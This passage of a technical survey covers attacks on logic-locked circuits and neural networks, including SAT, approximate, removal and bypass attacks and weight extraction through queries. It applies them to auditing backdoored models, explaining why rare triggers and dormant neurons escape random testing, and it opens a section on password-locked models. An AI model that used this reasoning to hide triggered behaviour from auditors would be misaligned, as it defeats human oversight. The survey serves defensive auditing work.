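The MLP was easy to attack because its layers narrow from 784 inputs to 256 neurons and then 64, which let the attacker isolate every key bit. On the two largest networks, checking and correcting took most of the attack's time. Lengthening the key from 128 to 196 bits multiplied the number of queries by more than four on the ResNet and by five on the transformer. Much longer keys might therefore be considerably harder to recover, but three key lengths per network are too few to be sure.

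Wrong keys barely lowered accuracy on the two largest networks. With a random 64-bit key, the ResNet was as accurate as with the correct one, and a wrong 196-bit key lowered either network's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Someone who only wanted to use these models without paying could have loaded any key. This is probably because the locks covered a small share of the neurons. In the MLP, where 128 key bits cover 40% of the hidden neurons, a wrong key made accuracy worse than guessing among the ten digits. Li and colleagues point out that an exact key is still valuable to someone who wants a private copy for preparing inputs that fool the original.

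Comparing the ResNet's numerical outputs at well-chosen points revealed all 196 bits of its key, even though an accuracy test would have suggested that the key did nothing. A normal benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that nothing in a network depends on a key.

Li and colleagues argue that their attack extends to locks that use an operation other than a sign flip, alter a single weight, or sit in other kinds of layers. They give reasons but report no experiments.

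### Locks that scramble every weight

HPNN leaves the size of every weight readable, but *Deep-Lock* (Alam and Mukhopadhyay, 2020) encrypts the weights. A standard procedure expands one master key into a separate key for each weight. The owner XORs each weight with its key, then looks up the result in a substitution table from the AES encryption standard. The user must supply the master key with every query, and a wrong key scrambles all the weights. Under 100 random wrong keys, the locked networks did no better than guessing.

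Alam and Mukhopadhyay tried only one attack, which was to retrain the locked network on 10% of the original training data. Deep-Lock networks did no better than guessing, whereas in results they cite, HPNN networks retrained on that much data reached 82.43% accuracy on pictures of clothing and 78.53% on CIFAR-10. This shows that the scrambled weights are a useless starting point for training, but an attacker who can query a working copy is a more serious threat. The attack on HPNN would not apply directly to Deep-Lock, because it calculates the bends from readable weights.

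*Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation* (2021) describes another keyed scheme, which needs no special training and gives unauthorized users inaccurate classifications. Li and colleagues list it among the schemes that an attacker can remove, because its key bits are not tied to the trained weights.

### Copying a network through queries alone

An attacker who can't read the weights can try to recover all of them from queries. Cryptographers took up this problem because neural networks, like block ciphers, alternate linear and nonlinear steps. The attacks again depend on bends in the network's output. A ReLU network's output is linear within small regions of the input space and bends wherever a neuron switches on or off, so the attacker can use each bend to learn about the weights of the neuron that caused it. The attacker recovers the first layer, uses it to calculate the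 inputs to the second, and continues layer by layer.

By 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov could recover a neuron's weights up to an unknown multiplier. The next layer can compensate for the multiplier's size but not its sign, and trying every combination of signs in a layer of 256 neurons would take 2²⁵⁶ attempts. HPNN hides this same sign, so someone who downloads an HPNN model has each neuron's weights but still has to find its sign, the step that stopped the 2020 attack.

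*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) showed how to recover the signs in time that grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. At a bend, the attacker makes a small change to the input that affects one neuron much more than the others, then makes the opposite change. The output usually changes more on the side where the neuron is active. Other neurons' reactions can make a single comparison misleading, so the attacker repeats it at about 200 points. On a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights, the attack recovered all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, using special methods for the first and last layers.

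Their attack needs numerical outputs, but many services return only a label such as "dog" or "car". *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) shows how to work from labels alone. Most bends can't be seen from labels, because the label is the same on both sides. But the boundary between "dog" and "car" is made of flat pieces and changes direction where a neuron switches, so the attacker can find such a point by following the boundary until it turns.

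Carlini and colleagues used this method to recover the 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers. But they tested the stages separately, attacking each layer as if they had recovered the earlier ones perfectly. They also didn't count the running time of one step, sorting the turning points by neuron, which would have taken weeks in its simplest form. They left a complete attack on a black-box model to future work.

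*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) disputes the claim about running time, which assumes that a polynomial number of queries is enough to make every neuron switch. In 20-layer networks trained on images of digits and clothing, some neurons' chance of switching shrank exponentially with depth. The paper calls a neuron "persistent" if it is almost always active and "dead" if almost always inactive. Failing to recover even one persistent neuron causes errors in the next layer. In the paper's tests, an unrecovered neuron in the ninth layer caused an error in the tenth that extra data reduced but did not eliminate.

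Ito and colleagues also offer a partial solution. A persistent neuron never reaches the flat part of its ReLU, so it behaves linearly, and the attacker can recover the combined effect of all such neurons from bends in the following layer. This worked on a layer where 13 of the 256 neurons were persistent.

All these attacks assume that the attacker knows the number and width of the network's layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. The attacker starts by guessing that a layer has one neuron, tries to continue the attack, and raises the guess until the results fit. If the guess is too high, the extra neurons show up as zeros in the weights recovered for the next layer.

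Shen and colleagues recovered the correct architecture of every network they tested, using between about 280,000 and 14 million queries. These networks were small, with at most 64 neurons in a hidden layer, and the attack needed numerical outputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues add that methods based on bends don't work on networks that use smooth functions instead of ReLU, because these networks have no bends.

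### Neurons that ordinary queries never activate

A backdoor could depend on a neuron that stays inactive until the trigger arrives. None of these extraction papers discusses backdoors, but they all encounter neurons that rarely switch between active and inactive.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues acknowledge that a limited number of queries won't reveal a bend for such a neuron. They consider this bad luck, don't expect it to happen, and argue that leaving the neuron out still gives a very close approximation of the network. Their trained networks contained some neurons that were always off but none that were always on. Carlini and colleagues found some "almost dead" neurons, which took a very large number of turning points to reconstruct. They warn that their attack could fail on a network built to resist it, and that it can't recover a neuron that has no effect on the boundary between classes.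 Li and colleagues mention permanently inactive neurons only because they make it harder to isolate key bits.

Ito and colleagues say that dead neurons are not critical because their output is zero. If each of a network's n persistent and m dead neurons leaves its usual state with probability at most ε, the recovered copy is correct with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε. With 20 such neurons and ε equal to one in a billion, the copy would be wrong on at most two inputs in 100 million.

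That is excellent for someone who wants to steal a model, but an auditor should not rely on it. The probability is for inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, such as random noise, but someone chose the trigger. A copy could match the original on practically every random input and still lack the backdoor because the extraction treated the neuron behind it as dead.

An auditor who has the weights doesn't need to extract them and can list the neurons that stay inactive on a large sample of inputs. But Canales-Martínez and colleagues found that ordinary training also produces inactive neurons, so the list would include some that are unrelated to any backdoor. The list might also miss a backdoor that depends on many neurons that are active for other reasons.

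### A wrong key that acts as a backdoor

After breaking HPNN, Li and colleagues suggest putting the key bits in the accelerator chip's arithmetic units, so that the bits interact more and affect the output more strongly. But *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* shows that a dishonest foundry could exploit the locking itself by making extra copies of the chip, activating them with a carefully chosen wrong key, and selling them.

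The lock in the experiments protects one hardware neuron. Under a wrong key, it adds a large error whenever the neuron's value falls within a narrow range, which the key determines. The foundry looks for a key that sets this range to values that are common for one class of input, such as one person's face, and rare for the others. It treats the key as the only adjustable number in the network and trains it to produce wrong answers for the chosen class. Li and colleagues train key bits in much the same way, but to find the correct key.

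The foundry needs the locked netlist and an activated chip with its internal test wiring open, so that it can observe individual neurons. It doesn't need to know or alter the weights.

The largest network tested, ResNeXt29, classified CIFAR-10 images. The chosen keys lowered its accuracy on the target class by 74 percentage points, averaged over two targets, and on the other classes by 1.7 points. In the smallest network, the damage was less confined to the target class. One key lowered accuracy by 37.4 points on the target class and by 22 points on another class. Attempts to steer the target images towards a particular wrong answer mostly failed, raising that answer's probability by only 1.15 points on average. The attacker can choose when the error occurs but can't control its size.

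This is a backdoor only in a loose sense, because the trigger is a whole class of familiar inputs. With ten equally common classes, the ResNeXt29 figures imply that overall accuracy falls by about nine points, and testing each class separately would expose the problem immediately. The paper describes the trigger as not very stealthy and suggests targeting rarer features in future.

The fault is in the chip, which is more worrying for an auditor. The weights are exactly those the owner trained, so even a perfect examination of them would find nothing wrong. The network misbehaves only when it runs on the compromised chip, so the auditor would have to test it there.

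### Which attacks need a known lock and an oracle

The attack on HPNN requires a working model and knowledge of which neurons are locked. Since the attacker knows the locked neurons, only their signs are unknown. The attacker needs the working model to determine each sign, because the bend is in the same place either way. The foundry also has to know where the lock is, and it uses an activated chip to observe the neurons, but it isn't trying to reproduce that chip's answers.

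Extracting a network through queries doesn't require a known lock, and Shen and colleagues' method doesn't require the architecture either. But extraction depends entirely on the oracle and copies only the behavior that the queries bring out, so it is the one attack of these that can leave out dormant neurons. Someone auditing a backdoored network has neither a known lock nor an oracle. Extraction is the closest of these attacks to the auditor's situation because it assumes the least about the lock.

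## Why rare errors resist exact attacks but not approximate ones

The SAT attack is fast when each answer from a working chip rules out many keys. After the attack appeared in 2015, designers looked for locks on which each answer would rule out only a tiny share of the keys. In 2016, Yasin and colleagues proposed SARLock, and Xie and Srivastava proposed Anti-SAT. Both are point-function locks, in which each wrong key causes errors on only one or a few inputs. These locks make the SAT attack impractically slow, but they also let a chip with a wrong key work almost perfectly, which other attacks soon exploited.

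### One error per wrong key

Both locks compute a signal from the data input X and the key K, and XOR it with an output of the original circuit, which flips the output when the signal is 1. In SARLock, the signal is 1 when X equals K, unless K is the correct key (Shamsi, Meade and colleagues, *On the Approximation Resiliency of Logic Locking and IC Camouflaging Schemes*, 2019).

In an idealized SARLock with an n-bit data input and an n-bit key, each wrong key produces a wrong output for exactly one input, the one identical to the key. The table shows these errors for n = 3 when the correct key is 101.

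| Input | Key 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | ✗ | | | | | | | |
| 001 | | ✗ | | | | | | |
| 010 | | | ✗ | | | | | |
| 011 | | | | ✗ | | | | |
| 100 | | | | | ✗ | | | |
| 101 | | | | | | | | |
| 110 | | | | | | | ✗ | |
| 111 | | | | | | | | ✗ |

Querying the working chip on 000 rules out only the key 000. The SAT attack has to rule out all seven wrong keys, so it needs seven queries. Yet a chip with any one of those keys gives the wrong output on only one input in eight.

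In general, the attack needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries, and each wrong key gives an incorrect output on 1/2ⁿ of the inputs. For n = 64, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ queries, which would take 585 years at a billion per second. But a chip with a wrong key, processing a billion random inputs per second, would make an error about once every 585 years.

A designer can make the errors more frequent by using a key shorter than the input. *Toward Efficient Evaluation of Logic Encryption Schemes* (2019) proves that a SARLock key of l bits gives an error rate of 1/2ˡ. A lock that is wrong on a quarter of all inputs can therefore have only two key bits, and the SAT attack then needs three queries.

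Anti-SAT uses a key with two halves, K₁ and K₂, each as long as the n-bit input X. In its simplest form, the output flips when X equals K₁ but not K₂. The output never flips if the halves are equal, so there are 2ⁿ correct keys. A query on X rules out the 2ⁿ − 1 keys with K₁ = X and K₂ ≠ X. There are 2ⁿ(2ⁿ − 1) wrong keys, so the attack needs 2ⁿ queries. With n = 3, each query removes 7 of the 56 wrong keys.

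### Counting the errors in two ways

*Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, 2021) derives a general trade-off by counting the errors in such a table by column and then by row. Suppose a lock has W wrong keys and 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the table contains E errors.

- Counting by column, a wrong key errs on E/W inputs on average, which is a fraction E/(W·2ⁿ) of all inputs.
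- Counting by row, an input exposes E/2ⁿ wrong keys on average, which is a fraction E/(W·2ⁿ) of all wrong keys.

The average fraction of inputs on which a wrong key errs equals the average fraction of wrong keys that an input exposes. Both are γ. If a typical query removes at most a fraction γ of the wrong keys, the attack needs at least 1/γ queries on average to remove them all. The paper's example has two input bits and two key bits. Two of the three wrong keys err on half the inputs and the third errs on all of them, so γ is 2/3, and each input exposes two of the three wrong keys. The bound is 1.5 queries, and the attack takes two.

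The bound holds only if the queries are typical, and a SAT solver may choose better ones. For example, a lock could give a wrong output on one fixed input whenever the key is wrong. Its error rate would be 1/2ⁿ, as in SARLock, but a single query on that input would remove every wrong key. Even for the three-bit SARLock, the formula gives eight queries instead of seven, because it counts the input 101, which exposes no wrong key and which the solver never picks. Zuzak, Liu and Srivastava exclude such inputs from the count in *Trace Logic Locking*.

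They also give a formula for the expected number of queries when the solver picks its inputs at random. For a key of k bits and an average error rate ε, it is roughly

1 − ln(ε·2ᵏ) / ln(1 − ε).

With a 16-bit key, the formula gives about 35 queries if wrong keys cause errors on a quarter of the inputs, and about 1,400 if they cause errors on one input in 256. It closely matched the number of queries in real SAT attacks on an eight-bit adder locked with SARLock and Anti-SAT.

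A lower bound on queries shows that rare errors can slow an attack, but not that frequent errors make an attack fast. The second half of this trade-off comes from *Logic Encryption For Integrated Circuit Protection* (Zhou, 2019), a patent application that treats breaking a lock as a problem in learning theory. A learning method is probably approximately correct (PAC) if it is likely to return a function that differs from the target on only a small fraction of inputs. Here the target is the original circuit, and each key gives one candidate function.

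Suppose the key and the input each have n bits, and every wrong key gives the wrong output on at least M of the 2ⁿ inputs. One random query fails to rule out a given wrong key with probability at most 1 − M/2ⁿ. After n·2ⁿ/M random queries, the probability that this key has not been ruled out is at most e⁻ⁿ. There are fewer than 2ⁿ wrong keys, so the probability that any of them remain is at most (2/e)ⁿ. For a 64-bit lock where every wrong key gives the wrong output on at least 1% of inputs, 6,400 random queries leave only the correct key, with at most about a three-in-a-billion chance of failure.

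Zhou also claims that M multiplied by the smallest possible number of queries can never exceed 2ⁿ. Shamsi, Meade and colleagues agree that there is a trade-off, but they found an error in the proof. It replaces two queries with one, although those two may have ruled out other keys as well. The error doesn't affect the argument about random queries.

Liu and colleagues tested how the trade-off affects a real design by simulating a 32-bit processor with a locked multiplier. They used SFLL, a lock whose error rate the designer can adjust, and ran ordinary programs and image classifiers on the processor with approximately correct keys. The lock visibly reduced the accuracy of the most error-tolerant classifiers only when it was weak enough for the SAT attack to break in about 1,000 queries, which takes minutes.

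The Strong Anti-SAT lock keeps the average error rate low but makes every wrong key fail on at least one of m "critical" inputs, which the designer chooses because they matter to the application. If the solver picks inputs at random, the attack needs (2ⁿ + m)/2 queries on average. But the critical inputs together expose every wrong key, so an attacker who could guess them would need only m queries.

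### Settling for an almost correct key

A point-function lock causes few errors when the key is wrong, so designers combined it with an older lock that causes many, such as EPIC's XOR key gates. The older lock was supposed to make wrong keys useless, while the point function kept the SAT attack from finishing. Approximate attacks find the key to the older lock and stop without solving the point function, so only its rare errors remain.

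*Double DIP* (Shen and Zhou, 2017) attacks locks that combine SARLock with an older lock. It looks for an input on which two different keys give one output and two other keys give another, rather than an input on which just one key disagrees with another. Whichever output is correct, the query rules out at least two keys. No input can rule out two keys on SARLock alone, so the search ends once the key bits of the older lock are correct. Shen and Zhou report that the attack defeated locks strengthened with SARLock.

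Small changes to the lock defeat Double DIP, according to Shamsi, Meade and colleagues. If the designer adds a key bit that does nothing, every key has an equivalent twin, and any query that rules out one rules out both. The search then never runs out of inputs. Anti-SAT has the same effect, since each query on it already removes 2ⁿ − 1 keys.

Their own attack, AppSAT, decides when to stop by testing. It works as follows:

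1. Run the SAT attack for a fixed number of queries, 12 in their experiments.
2. Take any key that fits the answers so far and compare the locked circuit under that key with the working chip on 50 random inputs.
3. Add the inputs on which they disagree to the formula as new conditions.
4. Repeat until the measured error has stayed below a threshold for several rounds, then return the current key.

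The third step helps because the solver can otherwise keep working on the point function, ruling out its keys a few at a time while keys that cause frequent errors remain. In tests on small random circuits, adding Anti-SAT greatly slowed the SAT attack's progress towards an accurate key, and random queries sped it up again.

Shamsi, Meade and colleagues ran AppSAT on 71 benchmark circuits locked with both Anti-SAT and random XOR key gates. AppSAT recovered the XOR part of the key correctly on 68 of them and never needed more than 1,200 queries. Two of the three failures were on c2670, which contains a wide AND tree and had also resisted the original SAT attack, but the recovered circuit was still highly accurate.

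An attacker who wants a perfect copy can take a majority vote among three SARLock circuits with different wrong keys. No two of them are wrong on the same input, so the vote is always correct, but the combined circuit is about three times as large. AppSAT can also help locate the lock. Once the XOR key bits are correct, any wires that still differ between two copies with different keys lead to the point function's output. This method exposed Anti-SAT's output on every benchmark, and an attacker can then disconnect it.

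It is less clear how much AppSAT's random queries contribute. *A Comparative Investigation of Approximate Attacks on Logic Encryptions*, by Shen, Rezaei and Zhou, compared AppSAT with an ordinary SAT attack stopped after the same total number of queries. AppSAT solved 29 of 36 locked circuits and the interrupted SAT attack solved 27, so stopping early seems to account for most of AppSAT's success.

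They also built test locks on which different keys have different, exactly known error rates. The keys that AppSAT and Double DIP found for these locks were about as inaccurate as keys chosen at random. Every wrong key in these tests produced errors on at most one input in 128, and most did so far less often. AppSAT usually stopped after its first 24 solver queries because its random checks found no errors. Such checks can catch a key that fails often but can't distinguish an error rate of one in a million from one in a trillion.

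### How many random queries are enough

Learning theory has a standard formula for the number of random queries an approximate attack needs. Suppose there are N possible keys, the attacker tolerates an error rate of ε, and accepts a probability δ of failure. It is enough to make m random queries, where

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Zhou uses the following argument. A key with an error rate above ε agrees with the chip on m random inputs with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most N such keys, so the probability that any of them agrees on all m inputs is below N·e^(−εm). When m satisfies the formula, this bound is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every key that agrees with the chip on all m inputs has an error rate of at most ε.

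For a 128-bit key, ln N is about 88.7. If ε and δ are both 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, and the formula gives 9,333 queries, regardless of the lock's design or the circuit's size. Doubling the key to 256 bits raises the number only to about 18,200. The number of queries grows in proportion to 1/ε, so lowering the tolerated error rate to one in a billion raises the number for the 128-bit key to 93 billion.

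The formula counts queries, not computing time. The attacker still has to find a key that fits all 9,333 answers, which may be infeasible. *On basing ZK ≠ BPP on the hardness of PAC learning* notes that the known methods for learning even some seemingly elementary classes of functions take more than polynomial time.

Shamsi, Meade and colleagues modified SARLock by replacing some of its AND gates with OR gates, so that each wrong key fails on more inputs. With 25 key bits and ten OR gates on the circuit c432, each wrong key gives errors on 59,049 of the 2²⁵ combinations of the inputs that feed the lock, or about 0.18%. The researchers calculated that an attacker would need 2¹⁵, or 32,768, queries. That figure is too high, because by the formula about 12,500 random queries would rule out every wrong key with 99% probability. Even so, the exact SAT attack reached its two-hour time limit.

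A designer can make the SAT solver's computation hard. Zhou proposes inserting into the lock a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A SAT solver needed more than ten seconds to reverse one with a 140-bit input, and every query adds another copy of the function to the formula. But the function has to be strong enough. Shamsi, Meade and colleagues put up to three rounds of the lightweight cipher PRESENT between the key and the XOR gates, at about 1,000 gates per round, and their SAT attack still reversed it.

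### A limit on what any lock can achieve

AppSAT broke particular locks, but that does not show that every lock can be broken by an approximate attack. Shamsi, Meade and colleagues call a lock *approximation-resilient* if no algorithm can, in feasible time and memory, return a circuit with a negligible error rate with high probability. Shamsi, Pan and Jin (2019) prove in *On the Impossibility of Approximation-Resilient Circuit Locking* that for large classes of Boolean circuits, no lock can be exponentially approximation-resilient against an attacker with an oracle.

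The proof relies on established results in learning theory, which show that some classes of functions are simple enough for a learner to approximate any member from its inputs and outputs. If the original circuit belongs to such a class, the attacker can ignore the locked netlist and approximate the circuit by querying the working chip. Changing the lock can't prevent this, because the chip has to give correct outputs to its legitimate users.

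The result has several limits:

- It assumes an oracle, so it doesn't apply to a foundry that has only the netlist.
- It covers large classes of circuits, but not all of them. A circuit that computes a strong cipher is a likely exception, since its outputs look random to anyone without the cipher's key.
- It rules out *exponential* resilience. A learning method that is slower than polynomial but faster than exponential is enough for that, and such a method may still be too slow to use.
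- It concerns approximate copies. Shamsi, Pan and Jin show that a lock can provably prevent *exact* recovery while enlarging the circuit only polynomially.

They also prove that a weaker goal, "best-possible" approximation resilience, is achievable at polynomial cost. The idea is that the locked netlist should not help. An attacker who has it should do no better than one who has only the oracle and the size of the circuit. Beerel and colleagues write the condition as

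| Pr[A, given L and the oracle, outputs C̃ ≡ε C] − Pr[B, given the size of C and the oracle, outputs C̃ ≡ε C] | ≤ δ,

where L is the locked circuit, C is the original, and C̃ ≡ε C means that the attacker's circuit C̃ matches C except on a fraction ε of inputs. Both attackers have similar limits on time and queries.

Beerel and colleagues point out that no lock can satisfy this condition as written for any δ below 1, because the condition must hold for every A and every B. A could happen to have the right answer for some circuit C built in, while B always outputs a circuit that returns zeros. Their corrected version requires only that, for each A, there is some B that does comparably well without the locked netlist, and the same B must work for every circuit. Even if a lock meets the corrected condition, an attacker can copy the circuit approximately if it is easy to learn from queries.

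### Why an auditor can't settle for almost correct

Someone selling stolen chips can tolerate rare errors. *On the Limitations of Logic Locking the Approximate Circuits* considers chips for uses that tolerate imprecise arithmetic, such as neural network accelerators. In its experiments, circuits unlocked with an incorrect key could still give acceptable results, whether tested as single adders and multipliers or in a full application.

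The buyer of such a chip has more reason to worry. Zhou calls a wrong key with a very low error rate "a perfect Trojan horse", because testing is unlikely to reveal the error. Shen, Rezaei and Zhou describe an approximate attack as an exact attack combined with a stealthy Trojan that could someday crash the whole system. *On Oracle-Guided Random Circuit Learning via Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (Ahmed and Shamsi, 2026) lists Trojan detection among the applications of recovering a circuit's key through queries. In Trojan detection, an answer that is wrong on only one input in a billion may still miss the input that triggers the Trojan.

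The same arithmetic applies to backdoored neural networks, although none of these papers deals with them. Suppose two networks are identical except that one has a backdoor, whose trigger appears in one test input in a billion. Their error rates on test inputs differ by at most one in a billion. If the clean network passes a test for 99% accuracy, or even 99.9999%, the backdoored one will almost certainly pass too. The 9,333 random queries that give a thief a usable key have less than one chance in 100,000 of including the trigger. An auditor would need about 4.6 billion random queries to have a 99% chance of including it.

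PAC guarantees are also limited to inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, as is Ito and colleagues' error bound for copied networks. Whoever planted the backdoor can send the trigger every time, so the backdoor can do harm often, however rare the trigger is in the auditor's tests.

An auditor who can only test inputs therefore faces the same problem as an attacker who wants SARLock's exact key. If the trigger could be any of 2ⁿ strings, and a near miss looks the same as any other input, each test rules out only one candidate. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention 2⁷⁵ possible five-token strings, which would take more than a million years to try at a billion tests per second. Triggers that also work in fragments are easier to find, but approximate attacks don't help with the rest. AppSAT's strategy, if used on a network, would correct the frequent faults and then stop because its random checks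 would no longer find any errors.

The auditor can still reduce the number of tests needed by choosing prompts that are more likely to contain the trigger. If better prompts raised the trigger's frequency from one in a billion to one in a thousand, about 4,600 tests would give the same 99% chance of including it. Similarly, an attacker who can guess the critical inputs in Strong Anti-SAT needs m queries instead of roughly 2ⁿ⁻¹. Both reductions depend on information that random queries don't supply, so the auditor has to get it elsewhere, such as from the network's weights or from knowledge of what an adversary would want the network to do.

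## Removing or disabling a lock without its key

An attacker who has a locked netlist may not need the key. SARLock and Anti-SAT, the two point-function locks from 2016, leave the original circuit complete and only flip one of its signals on rare inputs. If the attacker can find the wire that carries the flip and fix it at 0, the circuit gives correct outputs with any key, without the errors that an approximate attack leaves.

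### Finding a lock by its biased signals

On SARLock, an attacker can follow the key inputs forward to the wire that flips the output. Anti-SAT often flips a wire deep inside the circuit, which makes it harder to trace. Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues, in *Removal Attacks on Logic Locking and Camouflaging Techniques*, find it by calculating how often each wire carries a 1. They define the skew of a signal x as

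s = Pr[x = 1] − 0.5.

A signal's skew is the probability that it is 1, minus 0.5, so it ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. The attacker assumes that data inputs and unknown key bits are balanced, meaning equally likely to be 0 or 1, which gives them a skew of 0. An AND gate with two balanced inputs outputs 1 a quarter of the time, so its skew is −0.25, while an OR gate's is 0.25. An XOR key gate, which combines a signal with a key bit, brings the skew back to 0.

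Anti-SAT's flip signal comes from an AND gate that combines two large trees of gates. With n inputs each, one tree outputs 1 for a single combination out of 2ⁿ, and the other outputs 0 for a single combination. Their skews (the probability of outputting 1, minus 0.5) are 0.5ⁿ − 0.5 and 0.5 − 0.5ⁿ, which differ by 1 − 2·0.5ⁿ. The difference is 0.75 for n = 3 and 0.99997 for n = 16, almost the maximum of 1. The signal probability skew attack calculates the difference between the input skews of every gate and picks the gate with the largest. That gate's output is almost always 0, so the attacker fixes it at 0 and deletes the logic that served only to produce it. If the designer also added an older lock, the SAT attack can then solve it.

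An attacker can find the gate without a working chip, so a foundry can do it before any chips go on sale. Yasin and colleagues tried the attack on 17 circuits with n = 16, and only one gate qualified in 16 of them. In s15850, two ordinary gates had inputs even more lopsided than those of the Anti-SAT gate, but the attack ruled them out because too few key inputs led to them. The attack took less than a minute on all but the two largest circuits, and about 83 minutes on the largest, which has more than 200,000 gates.

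A longer key makes the attack easier because it makes the trees more lopsided. The designer can choose less lopsided trees, but then each query rules out more keys and the SAT attack succeeds.

An auditor looking for a backdoor among a network's inactive neurons also has to rule out the harmless neurons, but has no marked key inputs to help.

### Key bits that never settle

A designer can hide Anti-SAT from the skew attack by adding XOR key gates inside the trees, which resets the skew, and by mixing the trees' wires with those of the surrounding circuit. Yasin and colleagues responded with AppSAT-guided removal, which does need a working chip.

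When AppSAT runs on a circuit that has both Anti-SAT and an older lock, the older lock's key bits soon settle on fixed values. Most of the Anti-SAT bits keep changing from one round to the next, because so many values fit the answers so far. The attacker follows these changing bits forward through the netlist to the gate where they all meet, with about half arriving at each input. That gate produces the flip signal, and the attacker can find it without learning the correct Anti-SAT bits.

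In tests on 18 circuits with disguised Anti-SAT blocks, this left a single candidate gate in 12 of them. In the other six, 10 to 938 candidates remained after an hour, but the right gate always ranked first.

Removal also works on some locks that hide wiring, if the attacker first learns what the inserted block does. McDaniel, Zuzak and Srivastava (2024), in *Removal of SAT-Hard Instances in Logic Obfuscation Through Inference of Functionality*, point out that Full-Lock's block only rearranges its N signals and inverts some of them. Changing one input of the block at a time shows where each signal goes, so 33 observations are enough for 32 signals, even though they can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. The attacker infers these observations from queries to the whole chip, then replaces the block with plain wires and inverters. Full-Lock's successor, InterLock, moves some of the circuit's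 own gates into the block, so an attacker who only removes the block loses part of the design.

### Keeping a wrong key and correcting its errors

An attacker can also leave the lock in place. In the bypass attack, which Xu and Shakya (2017) introduced, the attacker accepts a wrong key and adds a small circuit to correct its errors. On SARLock it works as follows:

1. Load two different wrong keys into two copies of the netlist, and have a SAT solver list the inputs on which the copies disagree. There are two such inputs, one for each key's error.
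2. Query the working chip on both inputs to learn which copy is wrong on which.
3. Keep one copy with its wrong key, and add a comparator that recognizes the bad input and flips the output back.

For a circuit with N inputs and one affected output, the correction takes about 2N gates. Xu and Shakya's solver found the inputs in under two seconds on every benchmark they tried. The corrected circuits were slightly larger than the originals, by about 1% for two circuits with few inputs and many gates. Most of them were smaller than the locked versions, because design software could simplify much of the lock once the key was fixed.

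If the designer has combined SARLock with an older lock, the attacker has to find the older lock's key bits first. Xu and Shakya found them with a variant of the SAT attack much like Double DIP. Their variant took between 442 and 820 queries on three circuits.

The size of the correction grows with the number of errors. When Xu and Shakya connected Anti-SAT to internal wires of c3540 instead of its inputs, some pairs of wrong keys disagreed on more than 50,000 inputs, too many for a small correction. But a lock whose wrong keys cause that many errors is easier to break with the SAT attack. The bypass attack also misses any input on which both wrong keys give the same wrong output.

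### Taking part of the circuit away

These attacks on SARLock and Anti-SAT succeed because the original circuit is intact under the lock. One defense put key gates on the inputs of large AND trees already in the circuit, so that removing the lock would remove part of the design. Yasin and colleagues found that large trees are rare in common benchmark circuits, and that the surrounding logic often lets only a few input combinations reach them. They recovered the key for a tree with 104 inputs in 273 queries, instead of the expected 2¹⁰³. The attack ran out of time on seven of 22 circuits, where the trees were close to the circuit's inputs.

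A more successful approach changed the circuit itself. In *What to Lock?*, Yasin, Sengupta and colleagues proposed TTLock, which they said provably withstands all known attacks, including removal. The designer picks a secret input pattern and redesigns the circuit to give the wrong output on that pattern. A separate restore unit flips the output whenever the data input equals the key. The correct key is the secret pattern, so when it is loaded, the restore unit corrects the wrong output.

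Yasin, Sengupta and colleagues, in *Provably-Secure Logic Locking*, explain this with a three-input circuit and the secret pattern 110. Suppose the original circuit outputs 1 when at least two of its inputs are 1. The table shows the outputs of the original circuit, the changed circuit alone, and the changed circuit with the restore unit under a correct key and a wrong key.

| Input | Original | Changed circuit alone | With key 110 | With key 010 |
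|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 ✗ |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 ✗ | 1 | 0 ✗ |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The skew attack can still find the restore unit, because its output is almost always 0. But an attacker who removes it is left with the circuit in the third column, which gives the wrong output on 110. The bypass attack also fails to correct this error. When the two copies have the wrong keys 010 and 100, they disagree on the inputs 010 and 100 but give the same wrong output on 110, so the solver never finds that error.

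The SAT attack can be as slow as it is on SARLock because the attacker doesn't know to query 110, the input that would rule out all seven wrong keys at once.

With a 64-bit key, though, the changed circuit is wrong on only one input in 2⁶⁴, so a thief might still sell it. Stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL) lets the designer make the changed circuit wrong more often. In one version, the circuit is wrong on every pattern that differs from the k-bit key in exactly h positions. There are C(k, h) such patterns, the number of ways to choose h positions out of k. Yasin and colleagues prove that this lock has k − ⌈log₂ C(k, h)⌉ bits of security against the SAT attack. For k = 64 and h = 32, the changed circuit is wrong on about 10% of inputs, but only 3 bits of security remain. The same trade-off between frequent errors and resistance to queries limits other locks.

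Another version lets the designer choose which inputs to protect, such as a restricted range of addresses in a processor, so that even rare errors can make a stolen copy useless for its purpose. The group built SFLL into a working ARM microprocessor, but NYU Abu Dhabi's *Implementing SFLL With No Structural Traces* (2018) acknowledges that an earlier chip left traces in the circuit that revealed the key.

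### Unlocking a model by training it

The closest equivalent to a removal attack on a neural network is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their password-locked models without the password to see how much of the hidden ability came back.

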